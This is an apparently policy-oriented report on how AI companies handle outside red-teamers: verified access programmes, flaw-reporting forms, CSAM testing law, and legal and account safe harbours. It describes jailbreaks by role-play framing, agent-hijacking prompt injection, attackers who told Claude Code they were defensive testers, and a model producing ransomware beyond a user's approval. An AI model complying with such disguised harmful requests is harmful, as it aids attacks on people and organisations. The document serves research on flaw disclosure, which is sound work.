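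Hobbyists are the most likely to find that applying isn't worth it. Existing Blue users had to buy a physical security key if they didn't own one. Liu's *OpenAI Trusted Access For Cyber's GPT-5.6 Daybreak-Blue Defensive Cyber Security Model* quotes an email that set a deadline of 1 September, which OpenAI later moved to 1 October. The stricter settings also turn off ordinary account recovery, so someone who loses all their keys may lose the account for good. If the whole process costs $80 in time and equipment, a consultant with 100 jobs a year spends 80 cents per job, while someone with one television to fix spends the full $80 on it.

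Verification also subjects researchers to more surveillance. Anthropic requires nearly everyone in its programme to let it keep their data to look for misuse. An approved researcher faces fewer blocks but provides a passport and a record of their most suspicious-looking prompts. In the rule B > p × C + h, verification may lower p, the perceived chance of a sanction, but it raises h, the burden of being watched. People who stayed away because they feared a ban might return, but those who stayed away because they dislike surveillance now have even more reason to do so.

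The security researcher whom Anthropic approved in April compares the programme to the identity checks that banks run on customers. In his view, "Offensive security research can't come from an anonymous account" under such a system. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym can still show Anthropic their ID in private, but the requirement excludes people who don't trust the company, or a government that might demand its records, with the link between their name and their prompts.

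Others can't get access because of where they are, whatever their conduct. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region and won't approve accounts where it is unavailable. According to its October description, Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These restrictions are reasonable if the concern is a hostile government, but a defender at a hospital in a country with such a government has the same malware to analyse as one in Ohio. More users will probably switch to GLM and similar models as a result.

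Verified access can also depend on the tool through which people use Claude. In the forum thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user of the coding tool Cursor learned in August that Anthropic's programme was open to Cursor's enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

There is some doubt about how much protection these measures provide. The researcher approved in April writes that Claude Code then produced ransomware for him, although his approval excluded it. If that was typical, the programme relied more on knowing who its users were than on blocking requests outside their approval. Anthropic has since replaced that single level of access with the three tiers, so his experience may be out of date.

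Neither programme does much for independent red-teamers who test the AI models themselves. They don't own Claude or Codex and usually have no permission to attack them, so the programmes don't authorise this work. Looser safeguards would also spoil many of their tests, because a red-teamer testing whether an ordinary user can get malware out of Claude has to face the same classifiers as that user. Red-teamers would gain more from a promise that the company won't close their accounts for good-faith testing, but neither programme includes one.

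## Where people report harmful outputs and what stops them

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations while building their own reporting form. Only 3 of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, and 9 offer some way to make a flaw public. The forms range from 7 fields, for OpenAI's security form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd, to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, which collects reports of attacks on AI systems. One system, designed by the OECD, isn't open to the public, though some governments use it internally.

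The table covers the forms of the three big companies as they stood between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Form | Meant for | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | Security vulnerabilities | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Google, AI vulnerability programme | Security vulnerabilities | No | 8 or 9 | Yes |
| OpenAI, Report Content | Harmful content | No | 6 to 9 | No |
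| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | Security vulnerabilities | No | 4 | Yes |

### From discovery to developer

Suppose a chemistry student asks ChatGPT to play a character, and in that role it explains how to make a toxic gas. The same prompt works on Claude and Gemini.

The first obstacle to reporting is not knowing that the companies accept reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues found that many AI researchers didn't know about the existing channels, particularly those of OpenAI and Anthropic, though they don't say how many. Those researchers were looking for flaws, so a student who came across one by accident would probably know even less.

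People who find a flaw in a company's chatbot may be willing to report it but have nowhere to send the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found 96 AI vendors with neither a disclosure policy nor an email address for security problems. Another seven refused reports about AI, including Tripadvisor, which excludes attacks on its AI systems.

Doubt about scope can also deter people from reporting. The student has to decide whether a recipe for toxic gas is harmful content or a security vulnerability, because OpenAI has a separate form for each. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its vulnerability programme, and it sends content violations elsewhere. This doubt can make people afraid to report, since someone whose report is out of scope may not get any protection the programme offers.

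Reporting also takes effort. To tell all three companies, the student has to fill in 19 to 23 required fields, and telling the CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies fix shared software flaws, adds another 13. The forms require different information, so she can't paste in the same answers. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that many researchers report a flaw to just one developer or to nobody. Claude and Gemini will probably keep giving out the recipe if the student tells only OpenAI, because there is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

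Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a form, also called FLARE-AI, to remove most of this work. It has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and hides questions that don't apply. Users can download the finished report without the site storing it, or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. This should help people who don't know where to report or are put off by the effort, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports.

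Fear of a sanction matters most just before the student sends the report, because the company will learn what she did and possibly who she is. After that, most of the remaining obstacles are on the company's side. Staff have to reproduce the answer, which is hard when a chatbot responds differently each time, and they need details, such as the model version, that many forms have no field for. A reporter who never hears back may not bother next time, out of impatience rather than fear.

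### Whether a report exposes its author

Longpre and colleagues explained in their 2024 paper on safe harbours that companies' usage policies generally prohibit prompts that elicit a range of undesirable outputs. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms of service, so an accurate report of a jailbreak can document the reporter's own violation. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* notes that the rules don't allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security.

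An early version of the FLARE-AI form had a field labelled "policy violations", which some of the people consulted thought sounded like an admission of wrongdoing by the reporter. The team softened the label to "potential policy violations", but the field still collects the same information. A sample report in the paper's appendix, about extracting part of an OpenAI model, includes both a statement that the attack "potentially violates terms of service regarding reverse engineering" and a space for the reporter's email address.

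A developer may be able to identify someone who reports a flaw anonymously. Developers asked the FLARE-AI team for a way to find the session in which a flaw occurred, and a link to that session could lead to the reporter's account. Even without a link, a company that keeps its logs could search them for the prompt. An anonymous report to Anthropic may keep the student's name from the public and from whoever first reads the report, but Anthropic might still identify her.

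Anonymity also has drawbacks. The company can't easily ask follow-up questions, and the reporter may have trouble claiming credit. Longpre and Appel recommend a system that lets anonymous reporters stay in contact with the company while it works on the flaw.

Reporting could raise or lower the student's risk of a sanction, because the company already has the conversation and might review it anyway. Suppose reviewers would normally read 5% of conversations like hers and sanction the user in 40% of those they read, which is a risk of 2%. If she reports herself, a reviewer will read hers. But few people who want to make poison gas would alert OpenAI, so the reviewer has good reason to think she means well. Reporting would halve her risk if reviewers sanction 1% of people who report themselves, but make it five times as high if they sanction 10%. Without figures on how reviewers treat such people,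 she can't tell whether reporting is safer.

The best-documented suspensions of testers, such as Boucher's at Midjourney, followed tests or public posts rather than private reports. This is mildly reassuring, although someone who lost an account after reporting privately might well keep quiet about it.

On its security reporting page, OpenAI invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report flaws. The detailed rules are on a separate bug bounty page, and the reporting page doesn't cover what happens to a reporter's account. People who send OpenAI an encrypted report of a security incident must share the information "unconditionally", which seems to rule out asking for a promise of protection first. Anthropic was the only one of the three companies whose form allowed anonymous reports. Google handles content violations separately from its vulnerability programme, so a tester with a harmful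 answer to report can't assume the programme's rules apply.

### Why few reports don't prove fear

A company may receive few flaw reports because it has frightened its testers or because it has made its reporting form hard to find. Two hypothetical companies each have 1,000 users a year who find a serious flaw.

| | Know about the form | Of those, willing to complete it | Of those, not stopped by fear | Reports |
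|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50% | 70% | 90% | 315 |
| Company B | 90% | 70% | 50% | 315 |

Both companies receive 315 reports, but fear stops another 35 people from reporting at company A and another 315 at company B. If each company told all its users about the form, and the newly informed users behaved like the others, A would receive 630 reports and B only 350, because fear is a bigger obstacle at B than ignorance of the form.

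The number of reports also depends on how many people look for flaws and what else they do with them. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues write that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. These people are posting flaws publicly instead of reporting them to the company, and those who use their own names are evidently not too afraid of the company to do so. High counts can also mislead, since security researchers warned that slight variations on one prompt could flood a reporting system.

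The study discusses fear much less than it discusses people not knowing where to report, the effort of reporting, and doubt about what each channel covers. The five main problems it identifies are how to find the channels, what they cover, what information they collect, how recipients coordinate, and what guidance there is on illegal material. Fear comes up mainly in the discussions of anonymity and illegal material. But the study was about designing a form, so it was likely to find problems with forms, and its 49 experts were unlikely to include people who were too frightened to report anything. Longpre also led the 2024 safe harbour paper and co-wrote the 2025 article with Appel, so the three works are not fully independent evidence.

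### Material that is illegal to possess

Testers risk prosecution as well as a ban for some outputs. The main example is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which Longpre, Zhu and colleagues discuss under strict liability, a term lawyers normally use for offences where prosecutors don't have to prove a guilty state of mind. The concern here is that possessing or producing the material can be a crime even when the motive is to report it.

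The student with the toxic gas recipe can run her prompt ten more times, save the answers and send them to OpenAI. If an image model had produced CSAM, rerunning the prompt, saving the images and sending them could count as making, possessing and distributing CSAM. All three are illegal in the UK, and the law covers AI-generated images, according to the UK Government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). A tester may therefore have no lawful way to confirm or document the flaw.

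A tester who never tries to produce sexual images of children is obeying the law. The chilling effect occurs when people avoid more than the law requires. A researcher might stop testing whether an image model makes nude pictures of adults, because one of them could look like a child. Or she might get such a picture by accident and tell nobody, although a report without the picture could have helped.

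App developer Mark Russo uploaded a widely used AI training dataset to his Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*. Google suspended his accounts. He reported the dataset to a child safety organisation, which led to its removal, but he couldn't get back into his accounts for months. Google was responding to the upload, so the suspension wasn't retaliation for his report. Still, someone who hears the story may conclude that it is safer to delete such a file and say nothing.

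Of the 12 reporting systems, only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gives guidance on CSAM in its own form. Google directs researchers to a separate channel for illegal content. FLARE-AI asks about CSAM at the start, and if the answer is yes, it blocks the normal report and shows directions to specialised authorities.

Child safety experts had suggested a second track that would send the evidence to a body such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and give FLARE-AI a report that names the model but contains no illegal material. Blocking the report altogether is safer for the reporter, but the developer then has to learn about the flaw some other way.

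### Permission to test in Britain and the United States

The UK has begun to change its law so that some organisations can test for these flaws directly. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the UK AI Security Institute says creating or possessing CSAM is illegal "in all contexts", which has left developers with indirect and imperfect tests. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* more cautiously describes companies as "legally blocked" or facing "significant legal risk".

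The second description is probably more accurate, because some offences have defences. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence, not yet in force, of possessing a model adapted to make CSAM, with a defence for people who acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But the accused has to prove the defence, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison, so few testers would want to risk a trial even if their research might qualify.

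Since 29 June 2026, the Act has also let ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Parliament has to approve the regulations, and ministers then have to authorise each tester. By early December 2026, ministers appeared not to have made any such regulations. When they do, they can charge fees, set conditions, suspend a tester's authorisation and create fines for breaking the conditions.

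Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the defence extends beyond images of children to extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming techniques. Including grooming advice could matter for chatbots that produce only text.

AISI expects the government to authorise a "small number of organisations", such as AI developers and charities. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names the Internet Watch Foundation as one possibility. So an independent red-teamer will probably get no protection. Keeping the list short makes sense because a defence open to anyone who claimed to be testing a model would give offenders an easy excuse. But a red-teamer who comes across a child abuse image by accident will be in much the same legal position as before.

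In the United States, legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn has called for a narrow federal safe harbour for companies that test their models for CSAM. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that some states, including Arkansas, exempt such testing, but that these exemptions don't protect against stricter federal law. In early 2026, after a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok, Pfefferkorn urged Congress to hold hearings. According to Newser, she compared the situation to that of security researchers, whom the Justice Department protected in 2022 only after major hacks by Russian adversaries.

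Researchers can do some of this work without producing any images. MIT's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes a way to check LoRA adaptors, small add-ons that specialise an image model. The researchers feed random data into the model and measure how the add-on changes its internal activity, stopping before an image appears. In their tests, the method identified every add-on made for CSAM. But it requires access to the model's inner workings, so it wouldn't help a red-teamer who has only an ordinary account with an image generator.

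## Safe harbours for outside researchers

A safe harbour is a promise not to act against people who follow set rules. Software companies that want outsiders to look for security flaws often publish one. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour, which would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts. Both would cover tests for any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, so a tester could try to get hate speech or a poison recipe out of a chatbot and still be protected.

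### What the proposal asks of each side

Under the legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who does research in good faith and follows its published rules for reporting flaws. Four clauses spell this out:

- The company makes no claim under section 1201, the copyright rule against bypassing technical locks.
- It treats the research as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws.
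- It waives any of its terms that would forbid the research, but only for that research.
- If somebody else sues the researcher, the company makes it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

Without the waiver, a company could invite people to test its model and still treat the tests as a breach of contract. The clause on authorisation matters because AI companies may describe testing as hacking. Longpre and colleagues note that when the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into the model was hacking.

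These promises bind only the company, so a prosecutor could still bring charges. The proposal leaves criminal law to governments, especially for tests that might produce illegal images. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) point out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the US Congress encourages protections for security research but doesn't yet do the same for AI safety research.

The technical safe harbour is a promise to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise the accounts of good-faith researchers. A company would agree not to restrict research on the grounds that the results might hurt its interests. It would run an access programme with prompt, open and independent review of proposals. It would also offer a transparent appeal to anyone it restricts, and reinstate accounts it had penalised for good-faith research. "Reasonable efforts" is weaker than the flat promise not to sue,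 probably because no company can guarantee that its classifiers will never flag a researcher. Researchers would therefore depend mainly on the promise to reinstate their accounts.

In return, researchers test only systems the company has opened to testing. They don't invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service, destroy data or make the product worse for other users. If they come across somebody else's data, they stop, report it at once and delete their copies. They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

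Reid Southen and Tim Boucher, the two best-documented testers whom Midjourney banned, would not have met that last duty, because both went public without giving the company 90 days to respond. Midjourney had published no rules for them to follow, so it is hard to say that they broke any. But a company that adopted the proposal, which Southen co-wrote, could still refuse to protect someone who did what he did.

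### Judging conduct or approving people

Under the legal safe harbour, anyone may start testing without asking permission, but if there is a dispute later, they have to show that they followed the rules, in court if necessary. Longpre and colleagues took this idea from a 2022 proposal to protect research on social media, under which protection would depend on the conditions of access rather than on who gets it. An unknown student would have the same protection as a professor, but she wouldn't find out whether she qualified until somebody challenged her.

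A company that approves researchers in advance gives them that certainty from the start, and it can also loosen its classifiers for them. But it has to choose them by name and past work, before they begin testing, and it can pass over the people most likely to embarrass it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes one such arrangement, OpenAI's network of outside red-teamers. OpenAI selects the members, commissions the work and assigns it, and some members contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. For its campaign on biological risks, OpenAI asks applicants for their affiliation and experience, and those it accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

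The 2024 proposal combines the two approaches for accounts. Universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing power with researchers, would decide who gets access. Each organisation would have its own API keys and answer for any misuse of them. As a precedent, the University of Michigan acted as the intermediary for outside research on Meta's user data.

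Longpre and colleagues also sketch how a company could handle suspensions. Researchers would register before they start, giving their name, API key, institution, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. If the company's monitoring then flagged an account, staff would look for a registration. They could suspend an account that had none. If there was one, they would check three things:

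1. whether the account belongs to a recognised research institution
2. whether the violations match the registered topics and dates
3. whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules, for example by publishing a flaw early.

A suspended researcher could appeal, ideally to someone outside the company, with a decision in perhaps 30 days.

This sketch is practical because it gives a reviewer something besides the user's word to compare with the logs. But it again depends on who the researcher is. Southen is a film artist and Boucher works independently, so neither would have passed the first check. The paper does count nonprofits such as EleutherAI, a research group, among the institutions that could take part, and one of them might agree to vouch for independents. A company could also drop the first check and let anybody register. It would still get most of the benefit of registration,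 because it would have a dated statement of what the person planned to do.

### Why "sole discretion" weakens a promise

Longpre and colleagues consider the most important condition of a legal safe harbour to be that the company doesn't decide alone who acted in good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta both reserved "final and sole discretion" over that question.

If a company and a researcher disagree about whether she broke the rules, a judge could look at what she did if the safe harbour is an ordinary promise. If it instead leaves that decision to the company's discretion, the company's lawyers would argue that its decision is final. A court might still require the company to have decided honestly, but she would have to pay for a lawsuit to find out, and most people want a safe harbour to avoid lawsuits.

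The company also decides whether to honour its promise after seeing a researcher's results. Suppose 100 people report flaws, 90 of them routine and 10 deeply embarrassing. If the company honours its promise to all of the first group and half of the second, it can say it protected 95% of researchers. But someone with an embarrassing finding would have only a 50% chance of protection, and those are the findings the public most needs to hear about.

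Companies have a reason to want the final decision on who acted in good faith, since the term is vague and a thief who has copied customer records can claim to be a researcher. Anthropic softens its safe harbour clause by generally presuming good faith in anyone who follows a list of rules, and it applies the policy that was in force when the person reported the flaw. An outside arbiter would handle false claims just as well, without letting the company judge its own critics.

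### Seven companies in 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies. None offered a full legal safe harbour for research on harmful outputs.

| Company | Legal promise to researchers | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives users some reason | Has an appeals process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security, plus academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
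| Anthropic | Security only, at its sole discretion | Yes | No | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy, at its sole discretion | Little or nothing | No | None found |
| Cohere | None, but allows stress tests if testers report harmful outputs at once | Little or nothing | No | None found |
| Google | None | Little or nothing | Yes | None found |
| Inflection | None | Little or nothing | Yes | Yes |
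| Midjourney | None | Little or nothing | No | Yes |

OpenAI originally protected only security research. It extended this protection to model safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal, which is the clearest sign that the campaign changed a company's policy. The proposal still describes the new wording as ambiguous. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, was the most permissive of the seven companies about jailbreaks, but its policy contained no promise about lawsuits.

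A single column of the table can be misleading. Midjourney had an appeals process, but it also suspended the most researchers.

### What four of them promise now

Since then, the largest companies have widened what they will pay outsiders to find, but they mostly still leave out jailbreaks.

| Company | Harmful outputs | Lawsuits | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside the bounty; testers can email them in | Won't sue over security research that it judges to be in good faith | No promise |
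| Google | Outside the AI bounty; testers can report them inside the product | No promise in its general bounty rules of February 2025 | Can't guarantee that testers get a disabled account back |
| Meta | Only privacy or security problems, such as leaked training data | Won't sue if it decides that the researcher complied | Its ordinary terms still apply |
| OpenAI | Some kinds of abuse; jailbreaks only in private campaigns | Extended its promise to academic safety research in 2024 | No promise in its 2026 announcement |

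Anthropic's promise not to sue may not protect outside researchers who test its models. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models", and its bounty policy of May 2026 puts jailbreaks and harmful content out of scope. The company also says in both documents that it welcomes reports of jailbreaks, but its promise covers only people who follow the policy. It is unclear whether someone can follow a policy that excludes what they are doing, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise a tester not to rely on the promise.

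When Google launched its AI bounty in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000, it said a bounty wasn't the right format for problems with content, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It wants people to report those problems through the product, with details of the model and the context. That is a fair reason not to pay for these reports, since nearly anyone can make a chatbot write something unpleasant, and a cash reward for each example would overwhelm staff. But it doesn't justify withholding legal protection, because a company can promise not to sue people without paying them.

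OpenAI has gone furthest, opening a bounty in March 2026 for safety problems that aren't ordinary security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). It covers attacks in which hidden text on a web page takes control of a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope, but OpenAI may reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and can be fixed with a specific step. The programme also covers ways to evade a suspension or ban, so a researcher could be rewarded for showing OpenAI how a banned user gets back in, which Boucher was afraid to try at Midjourney. SecurityWeek reports that the programme follows the rules of OpenAI's security bounty with several additions, so any legal promise in those rules presumably applies here too.

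Meta makes the most detailed legal promise of the four. If it decides in its sole discretion that a researcher has complied "in all respects", it won't sue under the anti-hacking or copyright laws or complain to the police. It also won't take legal action over clear accidental or good-faith violations. But the bounty is for security bugs. In *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025), Meta welcomes reports about privacy or security problems in its language models, such as the extraction of training data. Getting a Meta chatbot to encourage an eating disorder is neither a privacy problem nor a security problem.

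Account protection has barely improved. Google is the most candid, advising researchers to test from a separate account because it can't promise to restore an account disabled because of their tests. This is useful advice, since a person's main Google account may hold years of email. Anthropic seemed to have no appeals process in 2024 and now has one. But an appeal is only part of a technical safe harbour, because reviewers don't have to reinstate a user who broke the rules for research.

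Many other AI vendors, as Piao, Li and Woods found, have no disclosure policy that a researcher could comply with.

### HackerOne's framework

In March 2025, Longpre and a larger group of co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which applied practices from software security to AI. They called for standard flaw reports and rules of conduct for researchers, broad company disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours, and a system to send each report to everyone whose product it affects. The FLARE-AI form came out of the proposals for standard reports and a system to distribute them. The proposal for disclosure programmes with safe harbours needed ready-made wording that companies could adopt.

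HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January as a companion to the Gold Standard Safe Harbor, its 2022 text for ordinary security research. HackerOne's guidance lists the 2025 paper among the recommendations that the new text follows.

An organisation that adopts HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* promises not to sue researchers over good-faith AI research or report them for it, even if they bypass its technical protections. It also gives them a limited exemption from terms of service that would restrict their work. If someone else sues a researcher, the organisation will confirm that the researcher acted in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the organisation has the information to do so. These commitments closely follow the legal half of the 2024 proposal.

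The definition of good-faith research is broad enough to cover jailbreaks. It includes testing for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", as long as the researcher tries to avoid harm and uses the results mainly to improve safety. It may exclude copying a model to build a competitor or withholding a finding until the company pays.

The framework has several gaps:

- It contains no promise about accounts. The exemption from the terms removes one reason for a ban, but a classifier that suspends people automatically doesn't know about the exemption.
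- The statement doesn't settle who decides what counts as good faith. HackerOne's guidance is that a company shouldn't decide alone and can't withdraw protection later, but it gives that advice on a separate page.
- Adopting the statement doesn't change what a programme covers. If a company adopts it and also lists jailbreaks as out of scope, a tester has to guess which text prevails.

The statement also covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, and many chatbots run on another company's model. If a bank adopted the statement for a chatbot built on Claude, it could promise not to sue a tester who jailbroke the chatbot, but it couldn't make that promise on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic might also warn the bank about the tests, since it judges API customers on their whole account. A bank that understood this might be reluctant to invite testers.

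HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and no AI developer seems to have announced adopting the statement since. Anthropic, a HackerOne customer, listed the Gold Standard on its old disclosure programme, which it closed in May (Anthropic, 2026). The record for the bounty that replaced it leaves the fields for both safe harbours blank, though that doesn't prove Anthropic rejected either one. The Gold Standard also didn't mean quite what a researcher might have expected, because the old programme's policy still gave Anthropic "final and sole discretion" over good faith.

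Adoption may be slow because organisations have to switch the AI version on, whereas new programmes get the Gold Standard by default. Even the Gold Standard covered only 171 of the 590 programmes (29%) counted in pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), nearly four years after it appeared. That count needs some caution because it comes from the maker of an automated testing tool, in a post dated 6 May that describes a change of 11 May as having already happened.

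The same audit found that 131 programmes prohibited automated testing and only two explicitly allowed it. Many red-teamers use software to try thousands of prompts, so they could lose their protection because of how they tested, even if the flaw they found was in scope.

CyberScoop quotes Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, as saying that the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". HackerOne had asked the department for guidance on AI and turned to the industry when it received none. The company sells AI testing, so it would profit if more organisations invited such testing, but the wording is no less useful for that.

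### European rules and whistleblower laws

The strongest commitment on accounts is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against those evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. Closing an evaluator's account would presumably count as technical retaliation.

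The evaluators have duties much like those in the 2024 proposal. They mustn't deliberately disrupt the model, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They also have to follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days, which is much shorter than the usual 90 days.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta refused. The commitment appears alongside the rules on evaluator access, and companies choose those evaluators using criteria they publish, so someone who tests Claude from an ordinary account without applying probably can't rely on it. The code covers the most serious risks from the most advanced models, so it also wouldn't cover a tester who found that an image generator copies film stills.

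Whistleblower laws are no substitute for a safe harbour, because they protect people who learn of wrongdoing through their work. The EU's directive covers employees, contractors and job applicants, among others, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects employees who work on safety risks at the companies that build the most advanced models. A red-teamer hired by a company might qualify in Europe, but these laws don't cover one who simply buys a subscription, because that person doesn't work for the company.

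### One tester under the different terms

Carol, a fictional pharmacist, tests chatbots in the evenings. She finds that Claude will explain how to forge an opioid prescription if she asks for it as a radio play scene. She reports this to Anthropic the same day and plans to publish in 90 days. She then tries 30 variations to see how far the flaw extends, and on the fifth day Anthropic closes her account.

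| Terms | Protection from a lawsuit | Protection for her account |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 proposal, main commitments | Yes | Reinstatement on appeal |
| The 2024 proposal, registration sketch | Yes | Probably none, since she didn't register and has no institution |
| Anthropic's bounty policy of May 2026 | Doubtful, since jailbreaks are out of scope | No promise |
| HackerOne's AI statement, if Anthropic adopted it | Probably | No promise, but a waiver of the rule she broke |

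Small differences in her conduct would change these answers. If she had asked Anthropic for $2,000 before sharing the details, she would have lost her protection under Anthropic's policy and very probably under the other terms. If she had tried the prompt on a pharmacy chain's chatbot, she would have needed a promise from the chain as well as from Anthropic.

Carol's case also shows why the proposal has two parts. Suppose the project is worth $300 to her, and she sees the same risks as the two researchers in the section 1201 example: a 10% chance of losing a $5,000 account and a 1% chance of a $40,000 lawsuit. Her expected cost is $900, so she doesn't start the project.

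A firm legal safe harbour might cut the chance of a lawsuit to 0.1%, which lowers its expected cost to the researcher to $40. The expected cost of a ban would still be $500, for a total of $540. A technical safe harbour might restore nine in ten closed accounts after an interruption costing her $500. A ban would then cost her $950 on average, so a 10% risk of one would have an expected cost of $95. Adding the unchanged $400 for a lawsuit brings the total to $495. Neither safe harbour alone is enough for her to go ahead with the research. With both, the total is $135 and she goes ahead. But if a "sole discretion" clause leads her to put the chance of a lawsuit at 0.6%, the total rises to $335 and she again decides against it.

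### Attackers who pose as researchers

The main objection to safe harbours is that criminals would claim to be researchers, which they already do. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers had told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company and doing defensive tests.

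Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people do, not what they call themselves. The attackers in Anthropic's case would have failed nearly every condition. They targeted other organisations' computers, took data and reported nothing to Anthropic, so a legal safe harbour would have given them no defence. The risk of being sued by an American company is also unlikely to deter people who work for a foreign intelligence service.

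The reply works less well for accounts. If a company has to investigate before it suspends someone, an attacker keeps access for a few more days. The registration sketch mostly avoids this because staff can immediately suspend an unregistered account, or a registered one if they still have concerns. An honest researcher gets the account back later. Advance approval is riskier because an impostor who is approved may face looser safeguards from the first day.

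The reply doesn't settle the harder case of biological weapons, where the model's answer itself may be the harm. In hacking, the harm comes from what someone does to another person's computer, and that conduct can be checked. But someone could obtain dangerous instructions for a biological weapon, report the flaw politely, wait 90 days and keep a copy, and their conduct would look perfect. For such topics it is reasonable for a company to approve people first, as OpenAI does in its biology campaigns, even though this shuts out people like Carol. The same caution is much less reasonable for forged prescriptions or copied film stills.

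A user's past conduct can also help a company separate genuine claims from many false ones. Suppose 10,000 banned users say they were doing research, but only 200 of them were. A reviewer who believed them all would be wrong 98% of the time. If the company considered only users who had reported a real flaw before the ban, and 150 of the genuine researchers and 50 of the impostors had done so, three-quarters of the remaining claims would be genuine. The other 50 researchers would lose out, perhaps because they hadn't found anything yet. Registration could help them by recording their plans before they have results.

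Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that others may weigh the risk of misuse differently, and they ask for more evidence on the trade-off.

### Do safe harbours lead to more research?

No published study seems to have measured whether a safe harbour increases testing of AI models. HackerOne says that legal ambiguity slows such testing, but its announcement contains no figures. A rise in research on ChatGPT in 2024 would be hard to attribute to the wider promise OpenAI made early that year, because the company's models were already among the most popular with red-teamers, the new wording was unclear, and new models kept appearing.

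Bounty programmes show that a lot of research goes on without strong promises of legal protection, and some researchers evidently accept the legal risk because the pay is good. Meta received nearly 10,000 reports in 2024 and paid more than $2.3 million to nearly 200 researchers, an average of about $11,500 each. Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products by October 2025, although its general bounty rules contained no safe harbour.

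But these figures don't count researchers who stayed away, and most of Meta's reports had nothing to do with AI. The ordinary bounties don't pay Carol for jailbreaks, so she has less reason to accept the same risk.

A promise not to close researchers' accounts would probably attract more testers than a promise not to sue them. Midjourney and others have closed researchers' accounts, but there is no well-known case of an AI company suing a good-faith red-teamer. A legal promise would mainly make people think a lawsuit is less likely, which could still matter a great deal to someone like Boucher, who feared one.

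## How to measure deterrence, with a worked study

No published study seems to have measured how many flaw reports AI companies lose because people fear a ban. A company could find out with a fairly simple experiment, and outsiders could learn part of the answer without its help. The worked examples below ask whether a warning about enforcement reduces legitimate flaw reports. All their results are invented.

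### What to count

The population is everyone who might send a report, including people who have never sent one. A workable definition is adults who tested an AI model for harmful behaviour in the past year or seriously considered it. We call them all testers, even though some have never tested a model.

The outcome is whether a tester sends at least one valid flaw report to anyone within 90 days. Reports to any recipient count because a tester who is afraid of OpenAI might report to a public database instead, which is displacement rather than deterrence. A reviewer who doesn't know which warning the tester saw should judge whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Severity matters because frightened testers may send as many reports as before, but about milder problems.

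The counterfactual is what the same testers would have reported in the same 90 days without the warning. Nobody can observe that, so each design needs a stand-in, such as other people, another company or an imagined situation.

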